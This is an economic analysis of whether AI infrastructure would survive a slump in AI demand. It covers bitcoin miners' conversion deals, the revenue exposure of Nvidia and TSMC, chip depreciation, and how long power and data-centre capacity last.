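AI companies go to miners mainly to save time. The investment research firm Bernstein argues that miners are selling earlier access to power, because a new developer might wait years for a similar grid connection (*Three Bitcoin Miners Control Two-Thirds of Sector's AI Deals*, 2026). A customer with $45 million per megawatt to spend can afford to pay well for a site that lets it start a year or two earlier.

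Construction still takes time. IREN signed its contract with Microsoft in November 2025 and delivered the first 50 megawatts about nine months later, but the buildings were already under construction when it signed. Hut 8 expected to finish the first hall 16 to 18 months after signing its lease. Core Scientific, a third miner, went from a 16-megawatt lease in 2024 to 485 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026. If that first lease was all it had delivered by the end of 2024, it has since added about 22 megawatts a month.

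### Three contracts

Miners supply AI companies with buildings or computing. Core Scientific and Hut 8 lease out buildings with power and cooling, and the tenant brings the computers. IREN buys the GPUs itself and sells Microsoft the use of them.

| | Core Scientific and CoreWeave | Hut 8 and Fluidstack | IREN and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the customer gets | Powered building | Powered building | Working GPUs |
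| IT capacity | 590 megawatts | 245 megawatts | 200 megawatts |
| Length | 12 years | 15 years | 5 years |
| Value | about $10 billion | $7.0 billion | $9.7 billion |
| Value per megawatt per year | $1.4 million | $1.9 million | $9.7 million |

Core Scientific's arrangement with CoreWeave comes closest to a simple conversion of bitcoin mines to AI computing. It started at Core Scientific's Austin campus, according to StatementDog's transcript of an investor call, *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. By the end of 2024, more than 500 megawatts were under contract, according to CoreWeave's prospectus. CoreWeave tried to buy Core Scientific in 2025, but Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October.

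The tenant also pays part of the construction cost. In the first quarter of 2026, Core Scientific spent $389 million on construction and equipment, of which CoreWeave funded a third (Core Scientific, 2026). Core Scientific raised another $3.3 billion by selling notes at 7.75% interest (Quartr, *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q1 2026 earnings summary*, 2026).

IREN's contract concerns its 750-megawatt campus at Childress, Texas. Microsoft pays 20% of the price in advance for each of four stages. TechInformed, citing IREN's filing with the US securities regulator, reports that Microsoft gets this money back as credits after the second year of service, so Microsoft is lending IREN part of the money for the chips.

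IREN also takes more risk than a landlord. Per megawatt, the contract brings in about $48 million over five years, and the GPUs cost $29 million. If IREN's buildings cost about as much as Hut 8's, it has only a few million dollars per megawatt left for five years of electricity, staff and interest. Its profit would then come largely from what the buildings, power supply and ageing GPUs can earn after the contract ends.

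The tenant at River Bend is Fluidstack, which runs computing clusters for other companies. Hut 8 (2025) announced that Google would guarantee the payments for all 15 years, and Particle, a news aggregator, names Anthropic as the company that will use the computers. Particle also gives the site's initial grid supply as 330 megawatts. The 85 megawatts above the site's IT capacity of 245 megawatts allow for cooling, electrical losses and some reserve.

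River Bend, however, is probably not a converted mine. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana as Site of $10 Billion Artificial Intelligence* presents it as a newly chosen location. Hut 8 seems to have brought experience in finding power and organising construction rather than an old mining site. A deal signed by a bitcoin miner is therefore weak evidence that bitcoin paid for what AI now uses.

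### How much is running

By 23 July 2026, Bernstein had counted more than 20 AI deals by former bitcoin miners. The deals covered about 7.5 gigawatts of grid power and were worth over $150 billion, of which $133 billion was for leased buildings. Three companies, Applied Digital, TeraWulf and Hut 8, held about two-thirds of the lease revenue.

By July, the miners had delivered only about 600 megawatts, or 12% of the contracted IT capacity. This implies that the contracts include about 5 gigawatts for computers, with the rest of the 7.5 gigawatts for cooling, losses and reserves. The AI chips that Epoch AI tracks draw more than 10 gigawatts, so the delivered capacity equals at most about 6% of that. The miners will become major suppliers if they deliver everything they have promised, but most of the buildings are due in 2027 and 2028.

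Core Scientific is further along than the group. A few days after Bernstein's count, it announced 15-year agreements with the chip maker AMD for another 530 megawatts, bringing its total to about 1.1 gigawatts. It was charging customers for 485 megawatts in the third quarter, or 43% of the total, according to Quartr's *Core Scientific (CORZ) Q2 2026 earnings summary*. The first AMD capacity is due in early 2027 and the last by the end of 2028.

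IREN had delivered only a quarter of Microsoft's order by mid-August, according to The Block's *IREN delivers first of four AI cloud deployments to Microsoft* (2026). It expected to deliver the remaining three of four stages by the end of the year.

Most public miners are moving away from mining. Core Scientific will stop by 31 December 2026, according to PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026). TeraWulf wants to stop by early 2028, while IREN still mines bitcoin, but as a shrinking sideline. American Bitcoin and BitFuFu are among the few public companies whose main business is still mining.

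### What can go wrong

Bernstein praises the miners for delivering on time and rates their shares favourably. However, CoreWeave cut its revenue forecast in November 2025 because a developer was late with data centres, and the delayed sites reportedly included Core Scientific's in Denton, Texas. Microsoft can end its $9.7 billion contract with IREN if IREN misses delivery dates, according to Particle's *Microsoft Signs $9.7 Billion AI Compute Deal With IREN*.

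Funding is another limit. TBPN Digest's *CoreWeave co-founder Brian Venturo on GPU cloud infrastructure* (2025) summarises a July 2025 interview in which Venturo argued that CoreWeave was held back by the difficulty of finding capital for projects that did not yet have a paying customer, rather than by power or hardware. A miner with a grid connection but no tenant has the same problem, because it cannot pay $13 million or more per megawatt out of mining income. Several miners have sold bitcoin to raise cash. Core Scientific got about $175 million for some 1,900 coins in 2025, enough to build perhaps 11 megawatts at River Bend's full cost.

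Texas has also made it harder to add power. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 state law, introduced stricter rules for large new connections, generally 75 megawatts or more. These customers must also accept being cut off in certain grid emergencies if they connect after 2025. This makes older mining connections more valuable, but a miner that wants to expand well beyond its existing connection must follow the new rules.

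AI companies may eventually want fewer of the miners' buildings. Anthropic signed a $19 billion lease with TeraWulf, but it also announced in November 2025 that it would spend $50 billion on its own data centres with Fluidstack. A large AI company could use miners' sites only until its own are ready. Long leases protect the miners for a while, but tenants may not renew them.

### Sites built during a boom

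The miners' grid connections existed before AI companies needed them. AI labs had little interest in a 100-megawatt bitcoin site in 2021, since even CoreWeave was using only about 10 megawatts at the end of 2022. Miners paid for power capacity that AI companies later took over, so this is a case of another industry's demand creating an input for AI.

Neural networks had been improving quickly since 2012, and AI spending was already rising when miners built their biggest sites. The case shows that a site can switch from mining to AI within a year or two. Nobody has seen miners keep adding sites through a long period of weak AI demand, so the case is not evidence that they would.

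Most of the building now under way depends on AI customers. Core Scientific already had power connections from its mining days, but its contract with CoreWeave justifies the new data halls. CoreWeave generally orders GPUs only when it signs a customer, to avoid having unused equipment. If customers stopped signing, there would therefore be few spare chips. Any surplus would consist mainly of projects that companies had already started and power connections they had already obtained.

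In a stall, the number of new mining sites would depend on bitcoin's price. Bitcoin's system halves the number of new coins per block about every four years, next in early 2028, so miners need a higher price, more fees or cheaper electricity to keep their income steady. PRISM MarketView reports that bitcoin fell to about $55,000 in November 2026, from a record of roughly $126,000 the year before, and that mining revenue per unit of computing reached its lowest level in at least a year.

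### Could the sites go back to mining?

An unconverted site can keep mining as long as its machines earn more than their electricity costs. The grid connection works for both mining and AI, so the owner of a converted site could buy new ASICs and return to mining if it would be profitable.

Miners receive 3.125 new coins about every ten minutes, or roughly 164,000 a year. At $55,000 each, these are worth $9 billion. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimated in 2025 that bitcoin mining used 138 terawatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 16 gigawatts. If that is still about right, the calculation for an average miner, leaving out the small income from transaction fees, is:

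- Revenue: $9 billion ÷ 15,800 megawatts ≈ $570,000 per megawatt per year
- Electricity at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour: 8,760 hours × $50 ≈ $440,000 per megawatt per year
- Left for machines, staff and everything else: about $130,000

Hut 8 expects its River Bend lease to bring in an average of $454 million a year after operating costs. The site uses 330 megawatts of grid power, so that is about $1.4 million per megawatt, ten times the figure for mining. This comparison leaves out construction costs, which are far higher for an AI building than for a mining shed, but the difference in income explains why miners are converting.

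Mining would also be a poor fallback for a company that had borrowed to convert. Core Scientific owes $256 million a year in interest on its $3.3 billion of notes. If River Bend's ratio applies, the 590 megawatts leased to CoreWeave need about 800 megawatts from the grid, and the interest alone is around $320,000 a year per grid megawatt. Mining would cover less than half of that, even before the cost of buying machines. A much higher bitcoin price would change the result, but the 2028 halving will cut the reward for mining each block.

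Mining also could not absorb all the sites at once, because the number of new coins does not rise when more miners join. If all 7.5 gigawatts in Bernstein's count switched to mining, the average miner's revenue per megawatt would fall by about a third. Some other miners would then shut down, raising revenue for the rest, but mining still could not use all that power profitably.

Many sites would not be free to switch anyway. CoreWeave's customers typically promise to pay for capacity whether they use it or not, and Google has guaranteed Fluidstack's rent at River Bend until the 2040s. In a slump, the tenant might leave some GPUs idle or rent them out cheaply, but the building would remain reserved for AI. Contracts signed during a boom could therefore preserve an overhang for as long as the companies behind them could pay.

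If the owners could not pay, they might go bankrupt, but the substations would still be there. Core Scientific, for example, filed for bankruptcy in December 2022, after bitcoin's price collapsed and the company's power costs rose. It kept mining while it reorganised its debts, emerged from bankruptcy in January 2024, and leased its first 16 megawatts to CoreWeave the same year.

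## Whether other buyers would keep chips improving if AI demand fell

Chips get better only if someone keeps paying for new designs and factories, whereas a substation still works after its owner goes bankrupt. For decades, most of that money came from gamers and phone buyers. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, data centres accounted for $107.6 billion of Nvidia's $115.8 billion in sales, or about 93% (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Its other sales came to $8.2 billion, less than its $9.2 billion in operating expenses, which cover research, staff and other costs apart from making the products.

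Nvidia now reports all its revenue outside data centres as a single item called Edge Computing, which covers PCs, game consoles, workstations, robots, cars and AI-RAN base stations (mobile-phone masts that also run AI). As Wccftech notes, outsiders can no longer tell how much of this comes from games. Nvidia's *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* gives the last full breakdown, for the year to January 2026. Games brought in $16.0 billion that year, or 72% of the $22.2 billion earned outside data centres. At the same share, they would have brought in about $5.9 billion in the October quarter. The true figure is probably lower, because workstation sales had begun to grow much faster than gaming sales.

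Neither item matches the AI share exactly, because some data-centre chips do ordinary scientific computing and many workstation and robot chips run AI. But the error is small compared with a gap of $99 billion.

Gamers are still spending. The $16.0 billion is nearly four times Nvidia's entire revenue in the year to January 2013, just after AlexNet, but AI companies' spending grew much faster.

At TSMC, which makes Nvidia's chips, the change is less extreme. 张, in *台积电法说会*, gives the company's sales by type of product for the third quarter of 2026, and 3DTested gives them for a year earlier. In dollars, they work out roughly as follows:

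| TSMC's sales | Third quarter of 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| High-performance computing | $18.9 billion (57%) | $31.8 billion (68%) |
| Phones | $9.9 billion (30%) | $9.8 billion (21%) |
| Cars | $1.7 billion (5%) | $1.9 billion (4%) |
| Connected devices | $1.7 billion (5%) | $1.9 billion (4%) |
| Everything else | $1.0 billion (3%) | $1.4 billion (3%) |
| Total | $33.1 billion | $46.7 billion |

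High-performance computing accounted for about 95% of the growth in TSMC's sales, and phones for none of it. The category makes up 68% of sales, but it includes processors for PCs and game consoles, so AI's share is lower. Still, phone chips brought in nearly half of TSMC's revenue as recently as 2020.

### How AI crowds out the older buyers

AI servers, gaming PCs and phones all need DRAM. The high-bandwidth memory beside an AI chip differs from the GDDR on a graphics card or the memory in a laptop. But manufacturers make all of them in much the same factories, so a wafer used for one kind is unavailable for the others.

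AI's share of the memory market is harder to determine than its share of Nvidia's sales. *Graphics board shipments fall as costs rise* (Peddie, 2026) reports that AI has taken a growing share of manufacturing capacity, but gives no percentage. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), finance chief Colette Kress said the AI buildout was causing much of the scarcity. She said memory prices had risen more than Nvidia expected and would rise further the following year.

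Samsung's profits give some idea of how much memory prices have risen. Samsung, one of three large memory makers, made an operating profit of 107.4 trillion won on sales of 195 trillion in the third quarter of 2026, according to *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62.7조원 '사상 최대'…시장 전망치 웃돌아* (권, 2026). That is a margin of 55%. The growth rates in the same report imply a margin of about 14% a year earlier. Samsung also sells phones and televisions, which rarely have margins near 55%, so its margin on memory alone was probably higher.

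PC buyers bear part of that cost. Worldwide PC shipments have fallen by over 20%, and Edser (2026) links the fall to the memory shortage. Peddie reports that manufacturers shipped 11.2 million desktop graphics cards in the third quarter, 9.9% fewer than in the second. Shipments usually rise between those quarters because shops stock up for the holidays, and the average rise over the past ten years was 13.6%.

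The shortage has been worst for cheap graphics cards. PC Partner, which owns the brands Zotac, Inno3D and Manli, sold fewer cards in the first half of 2026 because it could not get enough parts, according to TechSpot's *PC Partner warns entry-level GPU shortages will get worse* (2026). Its average price rose by 10.7% and its profit more than doubled. A card maker can evidently profit from a shortage even when fewer gamers can afford its cards.

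Nvidia's own supply is also short. In February 2026, the company expected limited supply to hold back gaming sales in the coming quarters, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TechPowerUp's *Graphics Card Shipments Drop 9.9% in Q3 2026 as Buyers Pull Back* describes Nvidia's gaming cards as extremely scarce and links to reports that the company has cut supplies of its current series and may delay the next.

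The figures are mixed, though. Shipments of desktop cards reached 12.5 million in the second quarter of 2026, the most since early 2022. TechSpot's *GPU shipments surged 12% despite weaker PC demand and higher memory costs* (2026) reports that shipments of separate graphics chips for desktops and laptops combined rose 14.1% in a year. Nvidia's Edge Computing sales were 42% higher in the October quarter than a year earlier, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), although the whole industry shipped 6.6% fewer desktop cards.

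Higher prices and strong workstation sales could explain much of the rise in Nvidia's revenue. Peddie suggests that in the second quarter some gamers and PC builders bought early to avoid further price rises. If so, people still want graphics cards, but many are putting off buying them or settling for less. Peddie's firm expects annual shipments to fall from 44.8 million cards in 2025 to 33.6 million in 2028. That forecast might be too low if AI companies bought less memory and cards became cheaper again.

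But returning gamers could replace very little of the lost AI revenue. If card sales recovered from 33.6 million to 44.8 million a year and every extra card sold for $1,000, a generous estimate, the extra sales would be worth about $11 billion a year. Nvidia sells that much to data centres in less than ten days.

### If data-centre sales halved

Halving data-centre sales would remove $53.8 billion a quarter, about 6.6 times everything else Nvidia sells. Other buyers obviously could not fill a gap of that size. Nvidia might not need them to, at least at first. The table below applies the October quarter's gross margin of 74.8% and leaves operating expenses unchanged:

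| | Actual quarter | Data-centre sales halved | No data-centre sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | $107.6 billion | $53.8 billion | $0 |
| Edge Computing | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Total sales | $115.8 billion | $62.0 billion | $8.2 billion |
| Gross profit | $86.7 billion | $46.4 billion | $6.1 billion |
| Operating expenses | $9.2 billion | $9.2 billion | $9.2 billion |
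| Operating result | $77.5 billion profit | $37.2 billion profit | $3.1 billion loss |

Even after a halving, Nvidia's sales would exceed the $57.0 billion of a year earlier. At this margin, data-centre sales would have to fall by about 96% before the company made an operating loss.

The margin would not stay that high, because customers pay these prices only while chips are scarce. In early 2009, Nvidia's gross margin was 29%. At that margin, a fall of about 78% in data-centre sales would wipe out the operating profit. Even a slump that severe would leave Nvidia's data-centre sales above their level of only a few years ago.

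The table also leaves out what Nvidia has promised to buy. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter. The products it sold in the October quarter cost about $29 billion to make, so the commitments equal more than three years of purchases at that rate. If sales halved, the commitments would equal nearly seven years of purchases. Nvidia would have to take chips and memory it could not sell, or pay suppliers to release it. Either way, suppliers would be partly protected for a while, and chips might keep arriving after demand had fallen.

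Nvidia has also supported its customers. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion, which leaves about $150 billion for customers. Nvidia has also invested nearly $50 billion in leading AI labs and promised some data-centre operators a minimum income so that banks will lend to them. In August Kress expected labs with this kind of backing to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business in the following year. A slump in AI demand would therefore reduce both Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments, and might force it to pay out on its guarantees.

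In the worst case, Nvidia would have only its Edge Computing customers left. They spent $8.2 billion in one quarter, almost twice the whole company's revenue in the year to January 2013, when it was a viable business designing new chips about every two years. Chips cost far more to design now, but gross profit of $6.1 billion a quarter would have just covered the company's operating expenses of $5.8 billion as recently as autumn 2025. Gaming cards probably earn a lower margin than data-centre chips, so Nvidia would have to cut spending below that level. It could still afford to develop GPUs, though more slowly, and it would design them for games.

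### Kumar's argument about the newest factories

A GPU designer can shrink, but it still needs a foundry with better manufacturing processes to offer. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, argues that AI is all that keeps the most advanced factories worth building. Rakesh Kumar, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Illinois, reasons roughly like this:

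1. A new manufacturing process costs billions of dollars to develop, and a new factory costs tens of billions.
2. Each new process improves performance by less than the one before.
3. Manufacturers pass the costs on, so chips become more expensive.
4. Customers outside AI are reluctant to pay more, and the special features of AI processors are of little use to them.
5. Without AI, then, too few buyers would pay for the next process, and manufacturers could not keep investing.

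In Kumar's view, the chip industry was already heading for trouble, and AI only delayed it. The signs of an AI slowdown he cited in July 2025 were misleading, since Nvidia's quarterly sales have more than doubled since then. But his argument is about what would happen if demand fell, so it doesn't depend on when that happens.

Phones are the best evidence against the fourth step. In September 2026, Apple introduced the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max with a chip made on TSMC's 2-nanometre process, according to 권. This was TSMC's newest process and accounted for only 8% of its wafer sales that quarter. Some phone buyers evidently still pay for the latest manufacturing, as they did for the 7-nanometre and 5-nanometre generations.

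They may not be willing to pay much more for it, however. Kumar could cite TSMC's sales of phone chips, which were flat over the year even though the company had a new process to sell. But TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, told investors that expensive components were hurting consumer markets, and AI demand is a large part of why memory is expensive. So it is hard to know how much phone makers would spend on processors if AI were not driving up the price of other phone components.

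Cars and consoles fit Kumar's argument better. TSMC reports that 2025 was its fifth year of making 7-nanometre chips in volume for cars and consumer electronics, so those customers started around 2021, about three years after phone makers. A carmaker wants a chip that will be available for a decade, and a console maker has to sell its product for years at a price families can afford, so neither has much reason to buy the first wafers from a new process. These customers keep older factories busy, which helps TSMC recover its costs, but they don't pay for new factories in advance.

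Nvidia's sales to carmakers for use in vehicles grew 39% to $2.3 billion in the year to January 2026. Nvidia now sells that much to data centres in about two days.

Robots are also a doubtful case, because orders for advanced chips to run a robot's AI model are themselves part of AI demand. If customers gave up on AI because it had disappointed them, they would presumably give up on AI robots too. Robot orders could hold up better if demand slowed but people kept using finished models. The same is true of self-driving cars, though a car needs some chips whether or not it drives itself.

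Kumar is probably right about the features that only AI companies want. Gaming cards mostly do without high-bandwidth memory, and no phone needs the giant packages in which TSMC now combines several large chips. But he overstates the divide between what AI companies and other buyers want, because games now use AI to help draw their images. Gamers therefore benefit from the matrix circuits that Nvidia added for neural networks, and those circuits would probably stay on gaming cards even if AI companies stopped buying chips.

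TSMC's accounts can be used to estimate roughly whether the remaining customers could pay for new factories. Without high-performance computing, its sales would be about $15 billion a quarter, or $60 billion a year. That is more than its revenue in 2020, about $45 billion, when it was already making 5-nanometre chips. TSMC usually spends 30% to 50% of its revenue on buildings and equipment, which would be $18 billion to $30 billion a year. That might pay for one or two advanced factories annually. TSMC plans to spend $60 billion to $64 billion in 2026 and, over the next few years, to build 13 plants in Taiwan and five or six abroad, some of them for packaging.

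So advanced manufacturing could easily slow down, though Kumar's fear that it would stop is probably mistaken. At the working rate of 30% a year, price-performance rises by 69% in two years. If the same gain took three years, the rate would fall to 19% a year. After a five-year stall, a lab with its old budget could afford 2.4 times as much compute as before, instead of 3.7 times.

The slowdown would take time to arrive. TSMC expects trial production of A14, its next process after 2 nanometres, in 2027 and volume production in 2028. It has already done much of the work on A14 and has $126 billion in cash and securities, enough for about two years of spending at the current rate. A slump that began in 2027 would therefore mainly affect processes due around 2030 or later.

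### Cheaper chips from half-empty factories

In the short run, a fall in AI demand would probably make chips cheaper. Once TSMC has built a factory, it gains from selling any wafer for more than the cost of materials, power and labour, even if the price does not cover the cost of construction. TSMC would therefore have a strong reason to offer discounts if its factories were half empty. Makers of mid-range phones and consoles, which usually wait until a process is older, could then move to 3 nanometres several years early.

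TSMC can move capacity between products fairly easily. It is converting 5-nanometre equipment to make 3-nanometre chips, and it shifts work between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines as orders change. It normally stops adding capacity for a process once it reaches a target, but demand is so strong that it is building more 3-nanometre factories in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan. Those factories would be surplus capacity if AI companies stopped ordering.

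Memory makers could also switch to other products, since high-bandwidth memory consists of stacked DRAM chips. They would have little use for their stacking equipment, but they could use more wafers for graphics and PC memory. PC Partner could then get parts for its cheap graphics cards, and people who had put off buying a computer might buy one. But a glut of memory would also end Samsung's unusually high profits and remove much of the money for new memory factories.

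AI chips have the most room to fall in price. At a gross margin of 74.8%, Nvidia spends about $25 on a product it sells for $100. If competition for scarce customers pushed the margin down to 51.4%, its level in the year to January 2012, the same product would sell for about $52. A dollar would then buy 1.9 times as much computing with no technical progress. Chip makers take two and a half years to achieve the same gain when they improve computing per dollar by 30% a year.

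Such a price cut could more than make up for slower manufacturing. If five years of slow progress gave 2.4 times as much compute per dollar, and lower margins multiplied that by 1.9, buyers would get about 4.6 times as much. Nvidia would resist, and might make fewer chips and hold its prices. Its agreements with suppliers could also keep its own costs high for several years.

The discount would also depend on when a lab bought. Chips would be cheap during the slump because few companies wanted them. If every lab resumed work at once, they would bid prices up again, and the extra factor of 1.9 would shrink or disappear. Spare factories would limit how long prices stayed high, because a manufacturer with an idle 3-nanometre line can deliver AI chips within months, whereas a new factory takes years. Unused factories would therefore be part of the overhang, provided their owners maintained the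 equipment and did not convert it to other uses.

### How long an AI chip stays useful

Companies would also still own the chips they bought before the slump. Accountants spread a chip's cost over the years they expect it to be useful, and investors disagree about how many years that is. Michael Burry, famous for predicting the 2008 housing collapse, believes technology companies assume too many. He estimated that they would understate this cost by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, according to *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025).

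The research firm Alpine Macro disagreed. Ma reports that its analysts noted Google was still fully using AI chips that were seven or eight years old. They also wrote that newer software had made Nvidia's A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch, and that a company serving chatbot users can often make up for old chips by using more of them.

Google's example shows that AI chips can physically last for eight years. It is weaker evidence of what chips that old are worth, because Google has been short of computing power and would use almost anything that works. In a glut, old chips would compete with new ones selling at a discount. The software improvements are real, but they would not help old chips catch up, because engineers write new software for new chips too.

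The cost of running an old chip matters more, and it is low. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, or 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, which rises to about 1.7 with cooling and electrical losses. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for each GPU costs around $750. Data center space, at the rent CoreWeave pays Core Scientific, adds about $1,800. Together, these are less than a tenth of the GPU's purchase price of roughly $30,000. Repairs and staff would add to the total, but rental prices could still fall very far before an owner would do better to switch the chip off.

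That changes when power is scarce. Nvidia says its newest system, Vera Rubin, does 30 times as much work per megawatt as its predecessor. It presumably chose a favourable task for that comparison, but even a threefold gain would tempt an owner with a full data centre to replace old chips. During the current boom, companies may scrap working hardware early to free up electricity. In a slump, they would have spare power and less money for replacements, so they would probably keep the same chips longer.

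Slower progress would also help old chips keep their value. If price-performance kept improving by 30% a year, new hardware as fast as a five-year-old chip would cost 27% of that chip's original price. At 19% a year, it would cost about 42%. These figures compare only arithmetic speed, so an old chip with little memory would be worth less.

Ma also describes a proposal that would bring gaming hardware back into AI. Yardeni Research, an investment research firm, suggests linking unused chips in homes, offices and mining sites into one large network. The analysts concede that the network would be slower than a single data centre, and they could not find out how many GPUs anyone had connected this way. Slow connections would be as much of a problem for training as they were for the Ethereum miners' cards. But the network could run small models for users, which would free data-centre chips for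 training.

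## Whether power and data-centre capacity would outlast a slowdown

An AI chip might stay in use for eight years, while the power line that feeds it can last for fifty. If AI companies stopped expanding, most of the equipment that brings electricity to their chips would still work when they resumed. But someone would have to finish the half-built parts and maintain the rest, and other customers might have taken the electricity by then.

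### The parts of a powered site

A power station generates the electricity, and transmission lines carry it at high voltage, which wastes less energy on the way. Near the data centre, transformers in a substation lower the voltage. The building distributes the power to racks of chips and removes the heat they give off. These are rough figures for North America and Europe, and individual projects vary a lot:

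| Part | Time to build | Working life |
|---|---|---|
| Gas power station | 2 to 4 years, plus the wait for a turbine | 30 to 40 years |
| Solar farm | 1 to 2 years | 25 to 35 years |
| Transmission line | 5 to 10 years, much of it for permits | 40 to 60 years |
| Substation | 2 to 4 years, mostly waiting for transformers | 30 to 40 years |
| Data-centre building | 1 to 3 years | 30 years or more |
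| Cooling and backup power | Installed with the building | 10 to 20 years |
| AI chips | Months, if a factory has room | 5 to 8 years |

A utility that approves a transmission line during a boom may well finish it during a slump. *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, a 2026 report from the International Energy Agency, warns that data centres are built much faster than power systems can adapt, and that utilities cannot be sure how much electricity a new site will draw. Developers often start with a larger grid connection than they need and add servers over time, so some capacity is unused even while AI is booming.

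Data-centre buildings can become outdated long before they wear out. According to the IEA, the power density of AI servers rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025 and will rise another fourfold by 2027. A rack the size of a large refrigerator could then draw as much power at its peak as 65 households and weigh more than a pick-up truck. After a five-year stall, an empty hall might need new cooling and a stronger floor, though its owner could keep the substation, as the bitcoin miners could.

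### How much electricity data centres will need

The IEA's yearly *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026), which equals a constant draw of 114 gigawatts. That is about twice the current level (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026). The figure comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force (Evans, *IEA*, 2026). The scenario is not meant to show what would happen if AI companies lost their customers.

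AI accounts for much of the increase. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025, against 17% for all data centres, and the IEA's earlier report projected that use at the AI-focused sites would triple by 2030. According to Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet, the November outlook projects about $4 trillion of investment in data centres by 2030, with around three-quarters of the added investment going to AI sites. If AI sites also accounted for three-quarters of the added electricity use, they would consume nearly 390 of the roughly 515 extra terawatt-hours.

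Other uses will add far more. The IEA's *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth* forecasts that the world's electricity use will rise from 28,200 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 33,600 in 2030. Its percentages, combined with the projection for data centres, give this approximate breakdown:

| Use | Extra electricity a year by 2030 |
|---|---|
| Data centres | about 500 terawatt-hours |
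| Air conditioning and heat pumps | about 800 |
| Everything else in homes, shops and offices | about 1,300 |
| Transport, mainly electric vehicles | over 540 |
| Industry, farming and the rest | up to 2,200 |

If data centres stopped growing, the world's electricity use would rise by about 3.3% a year instead of 3.6%. Demand from other sources also looks fairly robust. War in the Middle East has disrupted gas supplies and made electricity more expensive to generate in many regions, yet the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* still forecasts growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027. According to Evans, many governments now see electrification as a way to make their energy supply more secure. They would presumably still want electric cars and heat pumps if returns on AI disappointed investors.

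### Who would take the spare power

At that pace, other users worldwide would need only about six months to absorb all the extra electricity that data centres are due to use by 2030. But surplus capacity in the United States cannot supply demand in India. The IEA expects total US electricity use to rise by more than 420 terawatt-hours over five years, with data centres responsible for about half. Other American customers account for the rest, so they would need about five years to absorb the data centres' share. China will add 2,600 terawatt-hours over the same period, so it would absorb a surplus of that size within months.

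Outside demand has a different effect on power than on chips. When gamers pay for a better chip design, AI labs can benefit from it too, but a kilowatt-hour that charges a car is no longer available to a data centre. Strong demand from drivers and factories would keep utilities building through an AI stall, but it would also use up the power that AI no longer needed. Utilities with power to spare might also close their oldest plants sooner, which would shrink the surplus further.

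A site's own grid connection is easier to preserve, as long as the owner keeps paying for it and the utility does not take it back. The owner could also rent some of the halls to an ordinary cloud company, though such a company would seldom need such dense power and cooling. Converted bitcoin mines could return to mining but would earn far less.

Developers would first cancel the many projects that exist only on paper. Jiemian News reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would need more power than the current peak demand of all customers. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) counts 93 large AI sites worldwide with a projected capacity of around 50 gigawatts, roughly Britain's peak demand. Running day and night, they would use about 440 terawatt-hours a year, equal to most of the growth in the IEA's projection. The IEA does not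 expect every data-centre project to go ahead.

Sites with their own gas generators are more exposed to a slowdown. American developers plan them because grid connections take too long. Satellite images show that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. With no grid to cover breakdowns and sudden swings in demand, a developer has to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data centre needs. If the tenant left, the generators would have nobody else to supply unless the owner built a grid connection. The owner could sell the generators, though, because orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025 and buyers elsewhere are waiting for them.

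A gas-fired power station on the grid is quite cheap to leave idle, since much of its cost is fuel. Kitson reports that gas will supply around 60% of the electricity for American data centres by 2030. The owners of these power stations could run them less during a slowdown and still have them ready for a recovery.

### A one-gigawatt site, refilled after five years

Suppose a company finishes a site with one gigawatt of power for computers, AI demand then collapses, and the site stands empty for five years. At 1.3 kilowatts per GPU, it could have held about 770,000 H100s. If chips do 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, then after five years the same power supports:

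1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4 ≈ 5.4 times as much computing

The refilled site would match the computing power of about 4.1 million H100s, a fifth of all the AI computing power that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025.

The 40% matches Epoch AI's long-run estimate for leading chips. Nvidia's specifications for 16-bit arithmetic suggest slower progress:

| Chip | Year announced | Peak operations per second | Power | Operations per second per watt |
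|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 125 trillion | 300 watts | 0.42 trillion |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 trillion | 400 watts | 0.78 trillion |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 trillion | 700 watts | 1.41 trillion |
| B200 | 2024 | 2,250 trillion | 1,000 watts | 2.25 trillion |

The gain from the V100 to the B200 is also 5.4-fold, but it took seven years, which works out to about 27% a year. At that rate the refilled site would do 3.3 times as much computing.

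Shorter number formats further increase the operations a chip can do per watt. The B200 can do four times as many operations on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. A company that switched from 16-bit work on the A100 to 4-bit work on the B200 got about 11.5 times as many operations per watt in four years. But 4-bit numbers are too imprecise for some training, and designers have little room to make them even shorter. The IEA reports a much faster improvement, with the energy used per AI task falling at least tenfold a year. That figure includes gains from better software, so it doesn't measure how much more computing a new chip does per watt.

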